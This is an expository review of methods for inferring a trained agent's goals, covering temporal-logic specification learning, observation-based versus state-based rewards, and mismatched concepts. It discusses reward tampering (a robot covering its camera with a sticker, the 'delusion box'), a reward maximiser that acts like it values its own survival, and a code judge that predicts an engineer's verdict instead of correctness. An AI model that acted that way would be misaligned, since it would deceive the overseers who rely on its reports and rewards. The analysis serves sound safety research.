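When Cho and colleagues trained policies in new environments, the violation rate for the peg task rose to 63.3%. They attribute this partly to their training method, which sometimes produces policies that break the rule to gain reward, and partly to counting a single bad step as a violation. Every competing method led to more frequent violations of the true rule.

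The method returns the candidate whose policy acts most like the expert, even if no candidate is right. It also depends heavily on the assumed reward. Suppose we applied it to the mouse that runs to the corner, and assumed the cheese reward used in its training. A policy trained on that reward would go to the cheese, but the mouse doesn't in its recorded runs. The search would therefore look for a rule that forbids going to the cheese. The method would conclude that the mouse wants the cheese but is forbidden to go to it, even though its actual goal concerns the corner.

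Watanabe and colleagues avoid the need for negative examples by learning an automaton directly. Their program arranges the demonstrated traces in a tree and merges nodes whose continuations seem similar. It also estimates the probability of each transition, which captures preferences among ways of succeeding. They drew 1,000 traces from a known automaton for an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. The program recovered the automaton's structure exactly and its probabilities to within 0.02.

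They also reused five demonstrations from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, in which a robot must reach a charger and dry off first if it gets wet. The program took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier method. It learned the drying rule, but also that the robot must step straight from the carpet to the charger, because every demonstration that included the carpet happened to do so. The earlier method could not make this mistake because its language had no "next" operator, but for the same reason it would have missed such a rule if the rule had been real.

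The result also depends on a setting that controls how readily the program merges nodes. At a higher value, the drying rule disappeared and only "reach the charger" remained. Watanabe and colleagues solve this by supplying a safety formula that the learned automaton must obey. This makes sense for a designer who knows the safety rule, but an investigator who builds a rule into the automaton can't learn from it whether the agent follows that rule.

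### Asking about one trace at a time

Roy and Huang's program chooses its own examples. It lists every formula up to a given size that is consistent with the traces labelled so far, then picks a leading hypothesis and a rival. It looks for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. For example, a trace in which nothing holds at the first step and b holds at the second satisfies F b but not a U b. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas.

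They tested this on 36 target formulas, with a simulated teacher that checked each trace against the true formula. When the program compared its hypothesis with every remaining rival, it found an equivalent of the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces when any sequence of labels was possible, and 12.5 in gridworld environments. Each run began with ten random traces, so the program chose only the last few. Some searches involved more than 5 million candidates.

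The guarantee behind this result requires the true formula to be in the set searched, which Roy and Huang ensured in their experiments by setting the size limit one above the target's size. They also tested what happens when a wrong hint about the type of rule narrows the search. The number of successful runs fell from 100 of 100 to 74 when any sequence was possible, and from 80 of 80 to 43 in the gridworlds. The program widened its search only if no formula in the narrower set agreed with all the labels, so when a wrong formula did, the program returned it.

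Random checks rarely exposed such errors in the gridworlds. A faster version of the program, which compared only three rivals at a time, produced 135 wrong formulas. Testing each on 60 random runs caught only three of them, and testing on 300 caught 21. The undetected ones disagreed with the true formulas on at most 0.2% of random runs, so an investigator would have to deliberately construct runs that reveal the difference.

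A trained agent can't label traces as a teacher does, but an investigator can build an environment in which agents pursuing two different formulas should behave differently. To distinguish F(key ∧ F door) from F door, we could put a second door between the agent and the key. An agent that only wants to reach a door should use the nearer one, while an agent that wants the key first should walk past it. The agent's choice is weaker evidence than a teacher's label, because an agent that uses the nearer door may have wanted the key but failed to find it in an unfamiliar layout.

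The environment also limits which formulas any experiment can separate. In one of Roy and Huang's gridworlds, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can deliver one, so "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" are true of exactly the same possible traces. In the gridworlds, the program found an average of about 310 rival formulas per run that no possible trace could distinguish from its hypothesis, compared with about 14 when it could use any sequence of labels. An investigator who can change what is physically possible, for instance by starting the taxi with a passenger on board, can separate some of these formulas.

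## Rewards on observations and rewards on the state of the world

The labels in reward machines and temporal formulas usually describe the state of the world, such as "the agent has the key" or "the robot is in lava". But an agent acts on its inputs, such as camera images, and its goal may concern those inputs instead. An agent that wants a parcel on a doorstep behaves like one that wants its camera to show a parcel on a doorstep, as long as the camera image matches what is on the doorstep.

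### States, observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state directly. When action a leads to state s′, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The definition in Choi and Kim (2011), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, also includes the probability of starting in each state.

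The agent has to choose its actions using everything it has done and observed so far. A belief b summarises this history by giving each state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s. The sum predicts where the action led, and the factor in front corrects the prediction using what the agent saw.

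Suppose a delivery robot has dropped a parcel and is 80% sure that it landed on the doorstep. The robot's camera shows a parcel there 90% of the time if the parcel is on the doorstep and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the robot sees a parcel in the image, its confidence rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 97%. But if the robot has covered the lens with a sticker that looks like a delivered parcel, it sees the same image wherever the parcel landed, so it stays 80% sure.

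The robot's reward could depend on the state, the observation or the belief.

| Reward depends on | The robot gets 1 if | What the investigator must model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The parcel is on the doorstep | The relevant parts of the world, and what the agent believes about them |
| Observation | The camera image shows a parcel on the doorstep | The agent's inputs, and how its actions can change them |
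| Belief | The robot is at least 95% sure that the parcel is on the doorstep | How the agent forms and represents its beliefs |

Even a robot with an observation reward needs beliefs to plan, because what its camera will show depends on the hidden state.

The 95% threshold matters because a reward equal to the robot's probability that the parcel has arrived would lead to the same choices as the state reward. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect to become more confident just by looking, so only a real delivery would raise its expected reward.

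The threshold makes checking valuable in itself. Suppose the robot is 90% sure, can't try again, and can find out for certain at a penalty of 0.05. Under the state reward, checking lowers the expected return from 0.90 to 0.85. Under the belief reward, checking raises it from 0 to 0.85. A Boltzmann model with β = 5 predicts that the robot checks 44% of the time under the state reward and 99% under the belief reward. If the robot doesn't check, that is therefore 40 to 1 evidence for the state reward.

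### Why training leaves the choice open

A simulator may compute the training reward from the true state, or a program may compute it from a camera image. If the camera works and nobody interferes with it, delivered parcels, images of delivered parcels and confident beliefs that delivery has happened nearly always occur together. A policy that does well by one of these measures will then also do well by the others.

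In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training environment. They prove that this ambiguity makes goal misgeneralisation possible if the training method does not favour some agents that perform optimally in training over others.

They apply this to AI systems that answer questions. Suppose a system is trained on a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. It may learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the two objectives can lead to different answers about code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every optimal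 system predicts the engineer's verdict.

The result about perfect feedback shows only that an agent could learn the wrong objective. Real training methods may make one objective more likely than another, and Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on how trained systems generalise.

The agent's inputs may also differ from those used to compute its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses separate symbols for the two. If a camera above the door determined the robot's training reward, the robot might have learned to care about that camera's image, even if it never receives the image. An investigator who considers only rewards based on the robot's own camera would exclude this objective.

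### The parcel and the sticker

Suppose the robot has a parcel on board and chooses once between delivering it, at a cost of 0.5, and putting the sticker on its camera, at a cost of 0.1. Success is worth 1. With β = 5, the Boltzmann model gives:

| Objective | Value of delivering | Value of the sticker | Probability of the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on the doorstep | 0.5 | −0.1 | 5% |
| Image of a parcel on the doorstep | 0.5 | 0.9 | 88% |

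If the robot chooses the sticker once, the evidence favours the observation objective by about 19 to 1. If it delivers the parcel, the evidence favours the state objective by about 8 to 1. Under the belief objective, the robot would also choose the sticker 5% of the time, because it knows the parcel is still on board.

Without the sticker, the robot can only deliver the parcel or do nothing. Both objectives assign 0.5 to delivering and 0 to doing nothing. Both therefore predict a delivery 92% of the time, so observing any number of deliveries would leave the investigator's odds unchanged.

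The investigator's description of the environment can also exclude the goal the agent has learned. If the description leaves out the camera lens, no reward on states can distinguish a covered lens from a clear one. If it includes the lens, the investigator can rewrite an observation reward as a state reward by averaging it over the images each state produces.

Using the agent's images as the states has the opposite problem. Every candidate reward must then give the real delivery and the sticker the same value r, since their images are identical. Delivering is worth r − 0.5 and the sticker r − 0.1, so the model predicts the sticker 88% of the time whatever r is. The model can't fit a robot with the state objective, which delivers 95% of the time.

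If the investigator also has to estimate the costs of the actions, the misfit disappears. A cost of 1.1 instead of 0.1 for applying a sticker reproduces the robot's choices perfectly, so the investigator concludes that the robot wants the image but dislikes applying stickers. If that were right, the robot would stop delivering when somebody else applied the sticker, whereas a robot that wanted the parcel delivered, and saw the person apply the sticker, would keep delivering.

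Another solution is to let the reward depend on the history of actions and observations. For example, the robot could receive a reward for an image of a delivered parcel only if it has never applied a sticker. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a belief contains no more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can.

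A robot that refuses the sticker may still care only about its images. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes, an agent that covers its own camera loses information it may need to earn later rewards. Suppose this loss lowers the sticker's value by 0.5 under either objective. The sticker is then worth 0.4 under the observation objective, slightly less than delivering, so one delivery favours the state objective by only about 1.6 to 1. An investigator who ignored the loss would still calculate the odds as 8 to 1.

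### Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied a more powerful version of the sticker, a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its inputs in any way it likes. They gave the box to idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

One of these agents maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its input. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least p per step. Not using the box is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

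p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent with a goal defined on its observations would use the box to make the goal appear complete. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs would use the box to make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, because inputs it wrote itself teach it little about the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

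They also allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. This is because the reward-maximising agent can give itself full reward for as long as it survives. An investigator could easily mistake its goal for survival.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replied that an agent need not use the box if its utility depends on a learned model of the world. He was inspired by his concern for his dogs. He could not see them, but he could infer from his mental model that they were probably resting in the kitchen, and he did not want to be deluded about them.

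In his first example, three on-off variables usually cycle through seven patterns, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 when its action matches the third. It could overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because it would then miss disruptions and guess the third variable less accurately.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples, not a general proof. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing more from observing. The designer must describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model, so the description may not match anything in that model.

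*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines Hibbard's idea in a gridworld where an agent should gather diamonds but can also add fake ones to its view. A reward based on the agent's beliefs can remove the incentive to add fake diamonds, but only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. An investigator who infers a belief reward must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and further training may change how the agent represents them.

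This debate concerns what an agent would do if it had a given objective. It doesn't establish which objective training will produce.

### When a false belief looks like the wrong goal

An agent that cares about the world can still act as if it wanted something else when it has a false belief, like the person who walked to the closed café. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives a more drastic example, in which someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

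The delivery robot can make a similar mistake. Suppose it wants the parcel on the doorstep, but believes with probability q that the sticker will summon a courier to deliver it. It then expects the sticker to be worth q − 0.1, and prefers it whenever q is above 0.6. If the robot is certain, it expects the sticker to be worth 0.9, and the model predicts that it will choose the sticker 88% of the time, the same as under the observation objective.

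Suppose an investigator initially gives the state objective a probability of 90% and the observation objective 10%, and assumes that the robot knows what stickers do. After three stickers, the investigator is 99.9% sure that the robot wants the image. Suppose instead that the investigator had split the 90% into 80% for the state objective with a true belief about stickers and 10% for the state objective with the false belief. After three stickers, the observation objective and the state objective with the false belief would each have a probability of about 50%, and more stickers would not help tell them apart.

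An experimenter could let the robot discover that no courier comes, for example by showing it that the parcel is still on board. If the robot can revise its beliefs during an episode, it should then deliver the parcel itself, unless it only wants the image, in which case it has no reason to. But training may have fixed the false belief in the robot's network, and the robot might then keep using the sticker whichever objective it had.

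The key-collecting agent trained by Langosco and colleagues may have learned to pursue the key images in the corner of the screen, or it may have misidentified them as keys it could still collect.

### Inferring rewards when beliefs are hidden

Partial observability can affect the agent or the investigator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) separates cases where the demonstrator can't see the whole world from cases where the learner can't see the whole demonstration.

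Choi and Kim address the case where the demonstrating agent has a limited view of its environment. The investigator knows how the environment works, what the agent can observe and what it believes at the start. The investigator also has either the agent's policy or a record of its actions and observations, and so can calculate its beliefs at every step. One of their methods takes a sample of the beliefs the agent reaches and looks for a reward under which no one-step change to the policy would do better at any of them. These conditions are linear in the reward, so linear programming can find a solution.

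In four of five small test problems, the recovered reward led to a policy as good as the expert's under the true reward. In the fifth, a rover had to decide which rocks to sample. The expert's policy had a value of about 21.1 under the true reward, and the policy from the recovered reward had a value about 13.4 lower, although the two policies had equal value under the recovered reward. Ambiguity caused this failure, since the true reward was in the hypothesis space.

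A recovered reward can also turn a search for information into a goal. In one problem, two squares are heaven and hell, but the agent doesn't know which is which until it visits a priest. The true reward is 1 for heaven and −1 for hell. The recovered reward gave 1 for particular moves, and Choi and Kim observe that it exactly described the expert's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. The recovered reward produced the right policy, but someone reading it might conclude that the agent valued the visit to the priest.

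Three other algorithms received 2,000 recorded trajectories per problem. With 11 well-chosen features for the rover, all three found policies worth at least 20. With 1,024 features, which could still express the true reward, their policies were worth 19.1, 17.8 and −26.4.

The largest of these problems had 129 states. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) handles tens of thousands of states by adding a temporal logic specification of the task to the demonstrations. An investigator who doesn't know the agent's task can't supply this specification without assuming part of the answer.

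Choi and Kim's approach assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (2012) makes the same assumption about an expert and uses the expert's behaviour to learn how the environment works. If the expert were wrong about stickers, this method could treat the expert's mistake as a fact about the environment.

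Inverse rational control drops that assumption. It treats the agent as rational given its own model of the world, which may be false, and infers the model and the reward together. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for studying animals. The investigator sees the state of the world and the animal's actions, but not the animal's observations or beliefs.

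The parameters θ describe the reward, how the agent thinks the world works and how noisy its senses are. The researchers first train one network to act well for any θ in the family, given the agent's current belief. They then start from a guess at θ, sample observations the agent might have received, and calculate the beliefs those observations would have produced. Finally, they adjust θ to make the recorded actions and sampled observations more probable, and repeat the process.

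The method was tested on a simulated agent that steers towards a briefly visible "firefly" and has to estimate its own position from the apparent motion of the ground. From 500 trajectories, each about 5 to 15 steps long, the method recovered parameters close to the true ones. This shows that it can separate rewards from beliefs when the assumed family of rewards contains the agent's objective, but the test didn't cover objectives outside that family.

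The firefly model's reward depends on states and actions, not on observations. If an investigator applied a similar model to a robot that wanted only the image of a parcel, and left the lens out of the state, they could still explain the stickers by attributing to the robot a false belief about couriers. The investigator would infer the wrong objective even after widening the hypothesis space to allow false beliefs.

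An earlier paper, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), uses the same approach to learn an agent's internal model and reward function. In a seminar abstract about this research, Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network on a foraging task. The team inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour, then found the activity that represented them. Someone investigating a trained agent is in a similar position, and can also log the agent's inputs instead of guessing them.

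### Observations missing from the record

A log may omit something that the agent saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the data omit it, someone using standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors make the wrong choice 25% of the time.

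Their method estimates how much missing information would be needed to make such choices look optimal. It first fits one reward to all the recorded episodes, then freezes it and gives each episode its own adjustment, concentrated in a few regions of the recorded state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, and their average size measures how much information may be missing.

| Task | What the record contains | Accuracy with standard IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment |
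|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation with one hidden fact behind two choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation with two independent hidden choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Treating low blood pressure in intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Treating low blood pressure in intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

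The navigation accuracies cover only the regions where the hidden information matters. In those regions, the average adjustment grew with the number of hidden facts, not the number of decisions. In the intensive care data, adding features to the time-only record hardly changed the adjustment (13.6) when those features barely predicted treatment, while including all recorded features more than halved it. In a cancer treatment simulator, the adjustments also grew as Benac and colleagues hid more features.

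The method doesn't recover the missing observations. It assumes that the decision-makers are nearly optimal, so it attributes their apparent mistakes to missing information. Its adjustments change the reward, so an agent whose goal varied between episodes could produce the same result as an agent with a constant goal and unrecorded inputs.

It also measures only differences between episodes. If the delivery robot used the sticker every time, a single reward for applying stickers would fit the record without any adjustment. One adjustment per episode would not help with the key-and-door corridor either, because the agent's choice in the middle cell changes within an episode.

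## Features the investigator chose and features the agent learned

Even with a complete log of an agent's inputs, the investigator must choose which features to use in the candidate rewards. One camera image may contain thousands of pixel values, and candidate rewards need a much shorter list of features, such as "red" or "next to a wall". The agent has also learned to make its own distinctions during training. The distinctions that affect its behavior are its learned concepts, even if people have no words for them, and they may not match anything on the investigator's list.

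### How two vocabularies can differ

Suppose an office robot chooses a room to wait in and has learned to prefer rooms with a power socket it can reach. The investigator's list of features may leave out sockets, just as the list of "cheese" and "corner" left out the dish. The list may also be too coarse. If it includes only "has a socket", and the robot ignores sockets above desk height, the robot will pass over many rooms the investigator would expect it to choose, and under the Boltzmann model those choices would count as random error.

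A feature list that is too fine does less harm than one that is too coarse. If the investigator records the make of each socket and the robot ignores makes, the hypothesis space still contains the right reward, which gives every make the same weight. But the investigator needs separate evidence for each make's weight, and has none for a make that first appears in a new building.

A feature may also match the agent's concept in the training environments but not elsewhere. In the games of Langosco and colleagues, "the coin" matched "the right-hand end of the level", and "the cheese" matched "the corner", until the experimenters moved the coin and the cheese. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formal definition of this situation, a level fails to distinguish a substitute goal from the intended one if every optimal policy for the substitute is also optimal for the intended goal.

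A theorem shows that if returns lie between 0 and 1, and at most 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, some policy within 0.01 of the best average return pursues the substitute on every level. Training that accepts nearly optimal policies can therefore produce such an agent, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. An investigator who sees only a sample of the training levels may see none that distinguish the two goals.

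Finally, the robot may respond to something people have no word for, such as a pattern of edges and brightness that sockets share with air vents. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines have different concepts, so people should coin new words for those concepts. As a demonstration, the paper uses one new word to control the length of a language model's answers and another to make them more varied. Both words stand for ideas people already had, so the demonstration doesn't test whether people can learn a new concept from a machine.

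### How a listed feature takes a missing feature's weight

A missing feature often correlates with features on the list, and the investigator then assigns some of the missing feature's weight to them. Let φ be 1 if a room has carpet, let ψ be 1 if it has a reachable socket, and let each be 0 otherwise. The robot values each room at aφ + bψ, where a = −0.5 because it drives badly on carpet and b = 2 because it seeks sockets.

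Suppose the investigator has worked out the robot's value for every room from its choices, but has listed only φ. By least squares, the best weight c for carpet is the difference between the average value of carpeted rooms and that of bare rooms:

c = a + b × [P(ψ = 1 | φ = 1) − P(ψ = 1 | φ = 0)].

In the recorded building, 90% of carpeted rooms and 10% of bare rooms have a reachable socket. So c = −0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.1, and the investigator concludes that the robot likes carpet, although it dislikes carpet. The prediction fails in buildings where carpeted rooms are no more likely than bare rooms to have a reachable socket.

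| Building | Carpeted rooms with a socket | Bare rooms with a socket | Predicted advantage of carpeted rooms | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 1.1 | −2.1 |

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The investigator who concluded that the cross-seeking agent liked red made the same mistake, in a case where a was zero. If the investigator had recorded the second building instead, the term in brackets would be zero and the weight for carpet would be correct. The sockets would then look like noise in the robot's choices.

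Adding more features doesn't necessarily help. If the list also includes desks and lamps, which tend to be near sockets, the fitted reward divides the socket's weight among carpet, desks and lamps. The fit improves with each addition, even though neither desks nor lamps are part of the robot's goal.

A missing concept can also make the listed ones seem to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean reduces both. Without the concept of depth, the traveller can't explain this.

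Parisini and colleagues study classifiers rather than models of reward, and these classifiers use concepts named by people. Their measure of contradictions weights each concept by its effect on the classification. In simulations of a flat and a round Earth, it was higher for the round one, where depth affects both distances. An unweighted version found no significant difference.

### What the maze agents learned to pursue

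The maze experiment by Brown and Young can be used to check an investigator's features against those that guided a trained agent. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal each, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and 96 agents on two goals in turn. They trained others with an extra object that gave no reward, for a total of 298 agents. The agents saw only images, which did not identify colour and shape as separate properties of an object.

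The object scores predicted 89.7% of the held-back preferences, excluding near-ties, but they don't show which features produced those preferences. To find out, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape.

An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red and only a weak one for diamonds. An investigator who relied on the general tendency for shape to outweigh colour would have misjudged the second agent. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour, and agents trained on black goals learned to look for the shape instead.

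An investigator who recorded only colour while watching the first agent in its training mazes would attribute its behaviour entirely to red, because every goal there is both red and a cross. The investigator would then expect the agent to choose a red ring over a blue cross, but the agent's average scores favour the cross. The test pairs remove the correlation between colour and shape by showing each colour equally often with each shape. But in 60 of the 276 pairs both objects have the same colour, so a colour-only model can't predict which one the agent will choose. A shape-only model can't predict the choice in the 36 pairs where both objects have the same shape.

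An investigator can also go wrong by considering only the last training goal. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. A list limited to "red" and "cross" would omit its preferences for blue objects and diamonds.

When an agent was trained on two goals in turn and they shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second goal's new feature gained little. After training on a red cross, an agent that had already learned to seek a red object valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training also mattered in these cases, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

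### Predicting goals from the training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, using a method they call latent policy gradients. Each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting these values so that the agent reaches that stage's goal more often. It stops adjusting them once the goal's total value reaches a fixed target, which was about 1.4 in the fitted model.

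In a simplified version, all values start at zero and every increase is split equally between the goal's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond in total | Red cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.40 |

When the second agent starts training on the red cross, red already contributes 0.70. Reaching the target takes only another 0.70, and half of that goes to red, so the cross ends up with 0.35. Nothing reduces the diamond's value, so the agent still prefers its first goal to its second, even after training on the second.

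In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. When each stage is run with the fitted parameters until the values stop changing, the red diamond still scores higher, at about 1.86 to 1.43.

Brown and Young measured the model's error as the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted outcomes (reaching one object, the other, or neither). They compared the model with simpler versions and with scores fitted directly to each agent's behaviour. No Boltzmann model can have a lower error on these data than one with a separate score for every object and agent, so that model's result is 100% in the last column.

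| Basis for the prediction | Error | Share of possible improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with all outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0% |
| Last training goal only | 0.204 | 59% |
| Full history, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 69% |
| Full history, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 78% |
| Full history in order (the proposed model) | 0.151 | 79% |
| Colour and shape weights fitted to each agent's behaviour | 0.125 | 88% |
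| Object scores fitted to each agent's behaviour | 0.092 | 100% |

The proposed model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, compared with 77.3% for the version that used only the last goal. When Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures fell to 79.0% and 71.7%.

The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and its error was almost the same on training histories it had not seen (0.153). When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185. The last-goal version had an error of 0.264 on that test.

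In the table, a weighted sum of colour and shape achieves only 88% of the possible improvement, even with weights fitted to each agent. This suggests that some agents value particular combinations, such as red crosses, more or less than the sum implies. Part of the gap may just be due to the object scores being more flexible, since they use 24 numbers per agent and the weights use 10.

The fitted parameters also suggest that the agents didn't divide up shapes as people do. These parameters include a similarity score for each pair of features, which measures how much training on one raises the value of the other. The solid diamond and the hollow diamond, which people would probably call two versions of one shape, have a similarity of almost zero (−0.003). The solid diamond is more similar to the solid circle (1.28), and the hollow diamond is more similar to the ring (0.73).

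These agents may therefore have learned something more like "solid" and "hollow" than "diamond" and "round". Brown and Young don't draw this conclusion, and each object was drawn in a square of only 16 by 16 pixels, which may have blurred its outline. But an investigator who used one "diamond" feature for both solid and hollow diamonds would expect an agent trained on solid ones to seek out hollow ones, and the fitted model gives little reason to expect that.

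Training on rings also lowered the value of crosses, with a similarity of −1.46. Someone who tested a ring-seeking agent might conclude that it had learned to avoid crosses, even if it had never encountered one in training.

An investigator who knows an agent's training history can use these results to decide which features to list, starting with those of every goal the agent has been trained on. How far the results generalise is unclear. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. They also designed the objects, so they knew in advance to record colour and shape.

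### Whether agents' concepts will match human ones

Nobody has such a list for agents in richer environments. How well ordinary human concepts would work in its place depends on whether different kinds of minds learn similar concepts from the same world, which is disputed.

The optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to distant parts of the world. A gear has a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Third, a wide variety of learning systems will learn roughly the same summaries. If all three claims are true, the investigator's concepts are a good first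 guess at the agent's.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations. Each explains the connection between the sets with a hidden variable. Once you know that variable's value, learning one set doesn't help you predict the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she can work out her variable's value from either set of observations alone.

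The temperature of a gas meets these conditions. You can measure it from any large enough portion of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion give you no information about those of a distant one. The theorem holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

In goal inference, the trained agent takes Alice's place and the investigator takes Bob's. The investigator wants to express the agent's concept in human terms, so the agent's concept must satisfy the conditions. If only the investigator's concepts satisfy them, the guarantee is instead that those concepts can be expressed in the agent's terms. But an agent can pursue something that fails the conditions. A robot that learned to seek a particular scratch on a wall would be an example, because nothing else in the room indicates whether the scratch is there. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that suitable variables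 do not always exist.

The pessimistic view comes from work on ontology identification, which *Ontology identification* defines as the problem of giving an advanced agent a goal when its representation of the world may change in unforeseen ways. The paper's main example is a machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and its model of the world treats atoms as basic objects. If the machine discovers that atoms have nuclei, its new model may contain nothing that matches the old definition. It also has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, which the original goal didn't specify. The same problem could arise without new physics if the machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

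*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes translating a goal from an old model to a new one by mapping each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The mapping is chosen so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. If a new state corresponds to "diamond" with probability 0.7 and "graphite" with probability 0.3, and diamond is worth 1 and graphite 0, the new state is worth 0.7. An investigator could in principle translate an agent's goal into human terms this way. But this would require an explicit list of states for both models, and a trained network doesn't come with one.

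Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised further doubts. One distinguished the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that only one set exists, and pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Another expected "tree" to be a natural concept but "justice" to depend partly on human instincts and evolutionary history. A third described how Western anthropologists struggled to understand traditional Polynesian navigation, in which navigators track an island that may be imaginary.

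The post's author replied that minds need not use all the same abstractions, since people on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. The author's claim is that natural abstractions are distinct, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different versions of it. Even if that is right, an agent could have concepts missing from the investigator's list.

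Recent experiments give each side some support. Researchers have reported that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this convergence was an artefact. Wide networks can look similar by chance, and deep networks look more similar than they are when researchers compare many pairs of layers and keep the best match. After correcting for both effects, the paper found that networks still represented the same items as close neighbours, but the growth in overall similarity had largely disappeared.

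You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond local structure. They linked all the items in each network's representation into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. The larger the networks, the more their trees joined the same items directly, but the distances between items matched much less.

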